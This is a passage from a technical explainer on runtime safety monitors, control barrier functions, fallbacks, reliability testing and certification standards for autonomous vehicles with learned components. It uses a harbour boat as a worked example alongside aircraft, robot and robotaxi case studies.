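4. If not, the mechanism steps in. In a Simplex design, it switches to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. A safety filter instead changes the requested command as little as is needed.

If the example boat's planner requests 5 metres a second when the safe limit is 3, a safety filter would reduce the request to 3. A Simplex design might instead switch to a backup controller that stops the boat.

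The check in step 2 has to cover the future as well as the present. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the safety constraint, but no controller can prevent the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the available controls can keep the vehicle within those constraints indefinitely. Weaker brakes shrink the safe set but don't change the constraint set.

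Calculating a safe set in advance is often hard, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup controller during operation. If the simulation shows the boat coming to rest in clear water, the requested command is acceptable, because the boat could still stop after carrying it out.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that developers can replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, because the safety check does not depend on how that controller works. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is stricter and calls for a joint check of detection errors, response delays and the possibility of recovery after any change to the learned policy, the monitor or the backup. Hobbs and colleagues' argument holds if the monitor knows the true state and reacts in time. But a new policy may drive faster or approach obstacles from other angles, which can expose measurement errors in the monitor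 that never appeared under the old policy. The joint check is safer for a vehicle that relies on learned perception.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground. No learned component was involved. The pilot was the untrusted controller, and a better warning would not have helped because the pilot was unconscious.

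A simplified calculation shows why such a system cannot wait until the ground is close. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ and speed $v$, takes $t_r$ seconds to roll upright, and then pulls up with acceleration $a$ along a circular path. The height it loses before levelling out is

$$\Delta h = v\,t_r\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\gamma)$$

Suppose the aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 300 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to roll, and pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It loses about 320 m while rolling and 660 m while pulling up, so a takeover at 900 m would end in a crash even if the backup worked perfectly. Each second of delay adds another 210 m to the height lost. But fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over at 3,000 m would constantly interfere with ordinary flying. The monitor has to wait almost as long as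 it safely can, which requires an accurate model of the recovery.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that learned controllers had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 the year before. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. The dogfights are good evidence about the controllers in those flights, but they did not test a takeover by the safety pilots.

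The backup's strength also limits how long the system can wait before switching to it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) pairs a learned controller with a backup that pushes back in proportion to the system's tilt. If the backup applies 1 newton per degree and the motor can supply at most 10, it reaches full force at 10 degrees and cannot push harder at larger tilts. The system therefore switches to the backup when the tilt predicted for the next step exceeds a threshold set below the angle at which the backup reaches full force. The learned controller normally also chooses how long to hold each command, but after a switch the system uses the shortest interval so that the backup can adjust its force as often as possible.

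Having more than one backup controller can delay the switch away from an unverified controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a mobile robot several verified controllers and lets the unverified one continue as long as at least one of them could recover the robot. In simulations that used the same equations as the monitor, looking one step ahead was enough to guarantee safety. The team then used a more realistic simulator, which included effects missing from those equations, to find how far ahead the monitor had to look in practice. Experiments on the physical robot confirmed that this look-ahead was about right.

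*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes proving only the recovery manoeuvre safe. The normal controller runs unfiltered, and the system switches to recovery while a proven recovery is still possible. This requires an accurate model only for the recovery, which is an advantage when the normal controller is a large network that nobody can model well.

Sometimes a failure happens too quickly for a monitor to prevent it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a monitor on a robot arm run by a vision-language-action model. Like the sequential tests for unfamiliar inputs, the monitor accumulates evidence before it raises an alarm, which triggers a protective stop that locks the arm. It raised no alarms in runs without faults. In runs with faults, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 runs without the stop. It still sometimes left with the stop,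 mostly when the experimenters pushed with a force of 25 newtons or rotated the scene by a large angle. In those runs the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a learned monitor switches a humanoid robot from walking to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot cannot recover, or when its prediction is too uncertain. Under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. That may be enough time for the robot to brace itself, but some falls will have left less.

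### A barrier function for the example boat

Safety filters often use a control barrier function, which turns a safety constraint into a limit on the command. The boat provides a simple case. Suppose it is heading straight for a moored ferry at distance $d$ and has to stay at least 20 m away. The barrier function is the distance to spare:

$$h = d - 20$$

The boat satisfies the constraint as long as $h$ is not negative. To keep it that way, the filter allows $h$ to shrink only in proportion to its present size:

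$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and the designer chooses the constant $\kappa$. Since the ferry is not moving, the distance shrinks at the boat's speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$. Substituting this gives a speed limit:

$$v \le \kappa\,(d-20)$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ per second, the limit is 8 metres a second at a distance of 100 m, 5 at 70 m, 2 at 40 m and zero at 20 m. The filter passes on the planner's requested speed or this limit, whichever is lower. A boat that usually travels at 5 metres a second would notice nothing until 70 m. Even if it then follows the limit exactly, $h$ only halves about every 7 seconds and never reaches zero:

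$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

To follow the limit, the boat must also be able to decelerate at $\kappa v$, which is 0.5 metres per second squared at the start. Neutral does not brake the boat, so the filter must be able to command reverse thrust. If reverse thrust supplies only half that deceleration, the designer has to halve $\kappa$, and the boat must start slowing down at 120 m.

So far the filter has known the true distance. Now suppose the detector's range is wrong by $e$, so that the filter receives $d + e$. It then enforces

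$$v \le \kappa\,(d + e - 20)$$

and the boat approaches a distance of $20 - e$ instead of 20. If the range is 8 m too long, the boat ends up 12 m from the ferry. If it is 25 m too long, the boat bumps into the ferry at 0.5 metres a second. In fog, the range might settle at a default of 120 m, as in the earlier example. The speed limit then stays at 10 metres a second, and the boat hits the ferry at its full 5. Throughout the approach, the filter calculates a comfortable margin of 100 m. Its formula and its code are correct, but the guarantee applied to the true distance.

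If developers know that the error never exceeds some bound $\varepsilon$, they can restore the guarantee by subtracting the bound:

$$v \le \kappa\,(d + e - \varepsilon - 20)$$

With a bound of 8 m, the boat stays at least 20 m away. It may stop as far as 36 m away, because the estimated range could also be 8 m too short. This is a one-dimensional version of a measurement-robust control barrier function. Its weakness is that developers measure the fixed bound in familiar conditions, and the error in fog can be many times larger.

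### Margins that grow with uncertainty

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) replaces the fixed bound with one that grows with the perception network's uncertainty. On calibration data from familiar conditions, the method divides each error by the network's uncertainty score and keeps the largest ratio. During operation, the bound is that ratio times the current score.

For the boat, the score could be the spread between five copies of the detector. If the largest ratio of error to spread in calibration was 2, from a frame with an error of 4 m and a spread of 2 m, then a spread of 10 m in fog gives a margin of 20 m. But if all five copies make the same mistake, the spread stays at 2 m and the margin at 4 m.

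Yun and Azizan first tested the method on a small simulated racing car that estimated an obstacle's position from laser scans. A simple controller directed the car straight through the obstacle to a goal on the other side. The perception network had been trained only on small round obstacles. With round obstacles, an ordinary barrier filter got the car to its goal every time. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per filter with much larger squares, triangles and stars.

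| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from a single network (SCOD) | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both adaptive filters prevented every collision, but the one using the ensemble made the car nearly useless. Although the ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar shapes, its uncertainty rose so steeply that the margins left no room to pass. A model that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore make a worse filter if its uncertainty does not match the size of its error.

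Another test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. The picture was washed out, as it would be in dense fog, and a cube replaced the familiar sphere. The ordinary filter's collision rate rose from 2% to 97%, while both adaptive filters avoided all collisions in 100 runs each. The controller was designed to hit the obstacle and had no other destination, so the test did not measure how often a robot with a task would get stuck.

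The single-network version succeeded in experiments, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover it, because the guarantee requires the error to always stay within the margin. The margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time, and the true angle 54% of the time. Some of the misses may have been harmless, since an estimate that puts an obstacle too close only makes the car more careful. The result also depended on how many unusual calibration examples the researchers left out. When they kept nearly all of them, the share of runs that got stuck rose from 3.9% to 71.7%. A boat's developers would have to decide how many to leave out before they had seen the fog.

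*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a correction that steers as if the vehicle were in the riskiest situation that could have produced each perception estimate. The researchers learned the range of possible situations from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, gathered in three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

A theorem shows that a system corrected this way is safe if the controller is safe with perfect information and the inferred range always contains the true state. On data held back from training, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time, which at ten estimates a second would mean nearly one miss every second. Most misses probably do no harm, since the correction still made most of the unsafe runs safe, but the theorem holds only if there are none. Experts must also name the conditions that matter, such as rain and fog.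 The adaptive margin doesn't need such a list, but it does need an uncertainty score that responds to conditions nobody thought of.

### Monitors that share the fault

Both repairs still use the output of the network they are meant to guard against, so neither helps if the boat's detector misses a diver's flag altogether.

A monitor adds less protection the more often it fails in the same situations as the detector. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in 100,000. But if many of the misses happen because low sun blinds both the detector's camera and the monitor's, the monitor might miss 30% of the obstacles that the detector misses. Both would then miss about one obstacle in 3,300, which is 30 times as many. If the monitor uses the detector's own output, the rate can approach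 the detector's own one in 1,000, and the monitor adds almost nothing.

A second copy of the same system is poor protection because it can fail in the same way, as the standby unit on Ariane 5 did. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, because they share fewer faults. A radar is a better check on the boat's camera than another camera, since fog and glare affect radar much less. The radar might still miss a small flag on a plastic float, which reflects little of the signal.

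*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of what will happen next, recommends checking the final command separately from the plan, because if the planner and the learned model share an error, both can rate an unsafe plan as safe. The survey asks only for partly independent evidence, which is realistic because all the sensors on a boat, for example, are exposed to the same weather. It also notes that a backup cannot undo a collision or respond to a hazard that no sensor can detect.

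### Needless trips and disabled monitors

A monitor that intervenes too often can be as useless as one that never intervenes. In the humanoid tests, one comparison method switched to the balancing policy in over 86% of harmless states, so the robot could hardly have walked. Engineers would notice this at once and not deploy the monitor. A monitor that unnecessarily interrupts work once or twice a day is more likely to be deployed, and people then have a reason to turn it off.

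According to a Coast Guard investigation closed in March 2026, collision avoidance was off before a 2024 collision in Baltimore because an anchored observation boat would have disrupted the test. No estimate, learned or otherwise, could therefore have triggered it. The decision is understandable because the system would have correctly treated the observation boat as an obstacle, but turning off the whole function also removed protection against every other vessel. Marking the boat as a known object with a small exclusion zone would have allowed the test and kept the rest of the protection. Uber had made a similar trade-off when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

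Any estimate of a monitor's benefit should include the time it spends switched off. A monitor that prevents 90% of collisions while it is on, but is off half the time, prevents about 45% overall. A less sensitive monitor that prevents 70% and stays on is better, although it would score lower in any laboratory comparison.

Designers can also reduce needless trips without making the monitor less sensitive. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information back to the complex controller so that the complex controller causes fewer handovers. The paper's own design extends this cooperation to perception.

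Frequent interventions also hide problems in the controller. If a filter slows the boat 40 times a day, the boat's record may show no near misses even though its planner would have caused several. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends logging the requested command as well as the executed one. A rising number of corrections then gives developers an early sign that the planner has met conditions it handles badly.

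When automatic protection is off or fails, the last backup is usually a person, who may not be watching. The NTSB investigated a collision on Lake Erie between a recreational boat and an uncrewed research vessel of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. It found that the research vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). These findings do not attribute the collision to a learned model.

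### Choosing a fallback

When the monitor trips, the vehicle needs a fallback suited to the cause. For the example boat, even two simple fallbacks have opposite strengths.

| Situation | Shift to neutral | Hold position with the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer beside the hull | Safest, because the propeller stops | The propeller could injure the swimmer |
| Current running towards a breakwater | The boat drifts onto it | Safe |
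| Position estimate lost in open water | Acceptable for a while | Impossible without a position |

Whether a fallback helps a robot arm can depend on the learned policy controlling it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested five policies in simulation by changing something in the middle of a task, such as the position of an object or the camera, and then having the arm hold still, retry or reset. Retrying reduced average success by between 16.8 and 40.8 percentage points for all five policies, although it helped with some individual changes. Resetting made little difference on average for most policies. Holding still helped some policies and harmed others, so developers who replace the policy may also have to choose a new fallback.

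A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop or pull over, and often to ask a person for help. Pulling over can injure someone, as a Cruise car's pull-over did in 2023. Stopping and asking for help blocked traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers darkened traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

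The software had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But as a precaution, a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and some of them waited in the road for an answer. The public accounts do not show whether a learned component triggered the requests.

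Such a backlog can grow quickly from a small shortfall. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost immediately. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait seven and a half minutes. Each car's request is sensible on its own, but the fallback fails because a power cut makes the whole fleet need it at the same time.

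Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped cars were also blocking other driverless cars, so clearing the street might have required moving them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

Waymo's remedy was an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures. Fewer requests for confirmation shorten the queues, but also give remote workers fewer chances to catch a wrong estimate. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the workers had been correcting the cars, which Waymo has not published. Human confirmation isn't always safer, because in the Austin school-bus incident three weeks later, the car was right to wait and the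 remote worker was wrong.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, block roads and overload the phone network at once. Cars that need a remote answer to move would then get in the way of ambulances, and nobody would be able to reach the cars.

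Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It is not publicly known whether a learned component contributed. Waiting is only a temporary fallback for an electric car, because its computers and sensors keep using the battery.

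An operator can also apply a fallback to the whole fleet before individual cars need one. Waymo was following the forecast and had already reduced the number of cars on the road when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that one car nevertheless blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. The record does not establish whether either car misjudged the water. Withdrawing the fleet probably kept the number of stranded cars low, but passengers lost the service for hours.

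A planner can apply the same idea to a single vehicle by choosing only routes on which a fallback is always within reach. A drone that lands when its camera fails should avoid roads and trees. If it stays close enough to fields marked on its map, it can reach one using satellite positioning alone. The boat's planner could likewise keep the boat far enough upstream of a breakwater that, after a shift to neutral, a towboat would arrive before the current carried the boat onto the rocks. Such routes are longer, and in a narrow harbour they may not exist.

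## Testing and certifying the combined system

Keeping the boat in situations its fallback can handle helps only if the detector, control code, monitor and fallback all work together, and whoever approves the boat needs evidence that they do. Aviation has the most developed methods for approving safety-critical software, but while these suit the boat's control code well, they don't suit its detector.

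### Tracing code to requirements

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. The boat's stopping rule fits this process because a few lines of code implement it and a tester can try values just above and below each threshold. The links also reveal code that serves no requirement, which should catch leftovers like the alignment routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

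No single one of the detector's millions of weights implements "recognise a kayak". The detector is required to detect every vessel, but the labelled photographs specify what vessels look like, so the training data are part of the requirement. If the labellers skipped the kayaks, a network that ignores kayaks does what its data specify, and a code review would find nothing wrong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

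Testers of ordinary code also measure how much of it their tests have run. This shows them, for example, if no test has reached the branch that handles a missing range value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input, even a single photograph, exercises all the neurons to some degree and so gives 100% coverage.

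Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's guidance adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and checking it, so the whole process looks like a W. Developers must then show that the model behaves the same on the vehicle's own computer. If that computer rounds numbers more coarsely, a score of 0.801 might become 0.798, and a boat programmed to stop at scores of 0.8 or above would no longer stop.

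### The statistics of failure-free testing

Testing the complete system avoids the problem of tracing, because it does not matter which part was learned. But it takes a very long time to show that failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

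$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 hours without a failure, testers can therefore claim a failure rate below one in 100 hours. The same formula works for separate trials. Showing that a system meets Pai's allowance of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations would take 15,000 operations without a miss, which is feasible in simulation.

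The usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion hours. Showing this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for one vehicle running around the clock. A fleet of 1,000 would need 340 years. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

A failure count is valid only for the mix of conditions in which the testers collected it. Suppose a boat runs for 3,000 hours in July without a failure, with sun glare 1% of the time. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is then one in 1,000 hours. But only 30 of those hours had glare, so the bound for glare alone is one in 10 hours. If glare is present 20% of the time in December, the overall bound rises to about one failure in 50 hours.

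A new model also restarts the count of operating hours, unless other evidence shows that the change doesn't matter. A fleet of 1,000 boats that each run ten hours a day collects 300,000 hours in a month. If the developers release a new detector every month, no version runs long enough to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours.

Reliability claims based on testing often also assume that the tests are independent. If testers replay the same morning in a harbour ten times with a fixed network and identical conditions, they have tested only one morning. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives more cautious bounds,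 but these still require good statistical testing, in which software generates the test inputs at random.

Other evidence can reduce the number of hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines an assessor's earlier confidence with the test results and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that reviews and analysis have given an assessor a confidence of $\theta$ that the failure rate is negligible. In the worst case, if the rate is not negligible, it lies just above the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out. To be 95% sure that the rate is below $p$, the assessor needs

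$$n = \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

failure-free hours. With $\theta = 0.5$ this is $2.9/p$, hardly less than before. With $\theta = 0.9$ it falls to $0.75/p$, but a target of one in a billion hours would still take 750 million hours. With $\theta = 0.95$ it is zero, because the assessor was sure enough before the tests began. For extreme targets, the earlier evidence therefore has to do nearly all the work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about driverless cars, and considers the method more useful where the reliability target is less extreme.

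### A test programme for the example boat

Since the boat's developers can't wait for failures to turn up by chance, they have to look for them.

The developers can start by covering the operational design domain. Suppose they list six conditions, such as visibility, sun angle and type of obstacle, with five levels each. This gives 15,625 combinations, too many to try on the water, but 25 well-chosen tests can include every pairing of levels from two conditions, and 125 can include every combination of levels from three. Covering all pairs is a sensible minimum, because changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and varying the severity of one condition at a time would miss this. Because the tests deliberately include many rare conditions, one failure in 25 does not imply a 4% failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, the developers have to weight each result by how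 often its conditions occur in the harbour.

The next step is to inject faults at the interface between the detector and the control code. Testers alter the detector's output while the rest of the system runs normally. They can make the range too long, or freeze, delay or remove the score, without knowing which images would cause these errors. They then increase the size or duration of each fault until the boat gets into danger.

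Suppose the boat needs 40 metres to coast to a stop from 5 metres a second. If the score drops out when an obstacle is 100 metres away, the boat can still stop in time as long as the outage lasts less than 12 seconds. This limit gives the developers a requirement for the detector that they could not get from an accuracy figure. Testers should also inject brief, repeated dropouts, which can keep the three-frame counter from ever reaching three. They should confirm that the injected values reach the code, because in Mars Polar Lander's leg test the sensor signals did not.

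A search in simulation can find dangerous combinations that nobody thought to list. An optimiser picks a starting position, a current, an amount of glare and perhaps the timing of a fault, and the simulator measures how close the boat comes to an obstacle. If successive changes reduce the closest approach from 30 metres to 22 and then 9, the optimiser continues in that direction. When failures are rare, this usually finds them in far fewer runs than random testing. But a search that finds nothing does not justify the $3/n$ bound, because its cases are not random samples of ordinary use. The results are also affected by errors in the simulator, so the developers should reproduce some of the failures on the water.

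After every model update, the developers need to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. Suppose an old detector is wrong on 100 of 10,000 stored scenes and a new one on 80. The new one may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 others, which the developers should examine. They should also repeat the fault injection and the closed-loop simulations, because an error in the new model may trigger an old rule, as it did in Waymo's cars. Once they have retrained the model on a scene it failed, passing that scene shows only that the model has learned it, so they need new scenes of the same kind to test whether the correction generalises.

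### NASA's study of runway centreline tracking

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, applies several of these methods to a finished prototype for NASA. As in the TaxiNet study, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera's images, and a fixed controller steers. The prototype's designers supplied two trained networks, and the researchers tested both in a flight simulator.

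Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so 1,000 runs would take 50 hours. To use the runs well, the researchers' software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how far the aircraft will stray under untested conditions. The software then chooses the most informative next run, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and adds the result to the model.

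The researchers first compared the networks' estimates with the true positions. Network 1 was accurate overall but had a small bias on one side of the centre line. Network 2 was better on that side but had large errors far out on the other side. Both still worked satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller tolerated their errors. An assessor who had seen only the networks' errors might have rejected a system that worked.

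The complete system failed in other conditions. The aircraft could stray more than 40 feet (12 metres) from the centre line if its starting position and heading were outside a certain region. The training images came from typical runs that began at the end of the runway, so they did not cover an aircraft entering halfway along.

Time of day had a larger effect. The designers had trained the tested network only on images from 9 a.m. In the simulator, the system performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow lay on the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working. The controller, which had tolerated the networks' other errors, could not compensate for this one.

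The researchers also covered part of the image with a black patch to imitate dirt on the lens. Network 1 again did better overall but failed when the patch was in certain places. Network 2 was less sensitive to the patch's position.

He and Schumann turned these results into rules for a runtime monitor:

- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., and only on approved runways.
- If dirt appears in one of the places where network 1 fails, the monitor switches to network 2.
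- The network's outputs must not stay frozen for long or jump around.
- If the aircraft is already near the right edge, it must not point further right for more than 10 seconds.
- If neither network meets the requirements, a verified backup takes over.

Other rules prevent the monitor from switching back and forth between networks. In the 2023 version of He and Schumann's study, for instance, the picture has to stay blurred for 10 seconds before the monitor switches.

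The rules show how test results can define an operational design domain, but some of them seem too permissive. The time limit includes the first half hour of the afternoon decline. At 5 metres a second, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees to the right moves more than 4 metres sideways in 10 seconds. Several rules also rely on the network's own estimate of position, so a steady error in that estimate could satisfy them, although the monitor also receives data from the navigation system. The study does not give a failure rate for the aircraft with the monitor running, and all its tests were in simulation. It is therefore stronger evidence about how to find a system's limits than about how well the monitor enforces them.

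### Civil rules and standards in late 2026

Aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level D for minor ones. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA expects developers of learned components to show that their data represent the intended conditions, to test on independent data, and to quantify how well the model generalises. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first.

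EASA is also turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded as of September. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on advanced automation, which may operate without a person present.

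The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead works from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and pilots can ignore its suggestions. The agreement shows that existing procedures can accommodate a learned component when its failure would have only minor consequences.

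Both regulators are waiting for a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on anything higher. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, had planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that works as designed. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components, including how to set safety requirements, manage datasets, and argue from evidence that a component is safe enough.

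| Document | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Aviation AI that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Aviation AI that assists or works with people | Proposed; the second proposal is still to come |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Learned components in aviation | Draft |
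| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| IMO code | Autonomous cargo ships | Adopted in May 2026; voluntary |

To follow IMO's code, developers have to test whether each system recognises the limits of its approved domain, as well as its normal function.

Aviation has the clearest restrictions on learning during operation. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI. EASA's proposed rules exclude systems that learn in operation and those whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. The restriction on learning makes sense because a model that keeps changing accumulates little test time on any one version. If it changes every hour,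 the current version has been in use for less than an hour even after 3,000 hours of testing.

The restriction allows reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for the experimental rocket engine controllers, because developers can train such a controller in simulation and then freeze it. EASA's draft guidance includes the method, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in ED-324 by mid-2027.

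### Can architecture carry the safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some engineers want to base it on the architecture around the model, so that they need little evidence about the model itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, using simplified relatives of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. In its design, a neural network reproduces the original table of advice, and the system stores the right answer for every entry the network gets wrong. During flight, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

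The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table's entries. With the corrections included, the horizontal system took up almost a thousandth of the original space, and the vertical system less than a tenth. The corrected output matches the original table at every grid point. This would be true even with a poor network, though it would need a longer list of corrections. The match does not show that the table's advice is good, and inputs between grid points need separate treatment.

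This solution requires a right answer for every possible input, and in perception some inputs have none. Even the small greyscale images in the TaxiNet study, with 128 pixels of 256 shades each, have about $10^{308}$ possible versions. The proofs for such systems cover only the images that a generator can produce.

For perception, the architectural argument usually rests on a monitor and a fallback instead, which can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the boat's detector causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such situation in 10,000. If the two fail independently and the fallback always works, an accident occurs once in 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take 30 million failure-free hours. Testing the two parts separately would take 3,000 hours with the detector and 30,000 tests of the monitor, which testers can produce by fault injection. The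 combined confidence would be at least 90%.

But the calculation still needs evidence about the detector to establish how often the monitor has to act, whether the injected faults resemble real ones, and whether the same conditions make both the detector and the monitor fail. A detector that fails often will trigger the fallback often, and the fallback, which leaves the boat drifting, is not always safe.

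Regulators have so far continued to require evidence about individual components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be reduced simply because the component is part of a larger system. The FAA did not grant Collins such a reduction either. The FAA also wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It is concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process.

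The NASA study partly supports both sides. The controller made the networks' moderate errors harmless, so system tests were more informative than a list of those errors. But the training data all came from 9 a.m., which was reason to doubt the network in other light before anyone ran a simulation.

Developers need less evidence about a learned model if another part of the system can detect its errors. Radar can reveal a ferry that the boat's detector has missed, so the developers can rely partly on the radar. If only the detector can recognise a diver's flag, the safety case depends on it. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such flags, the developers would need about 300 varied, representative approaches to a flag without a miss.
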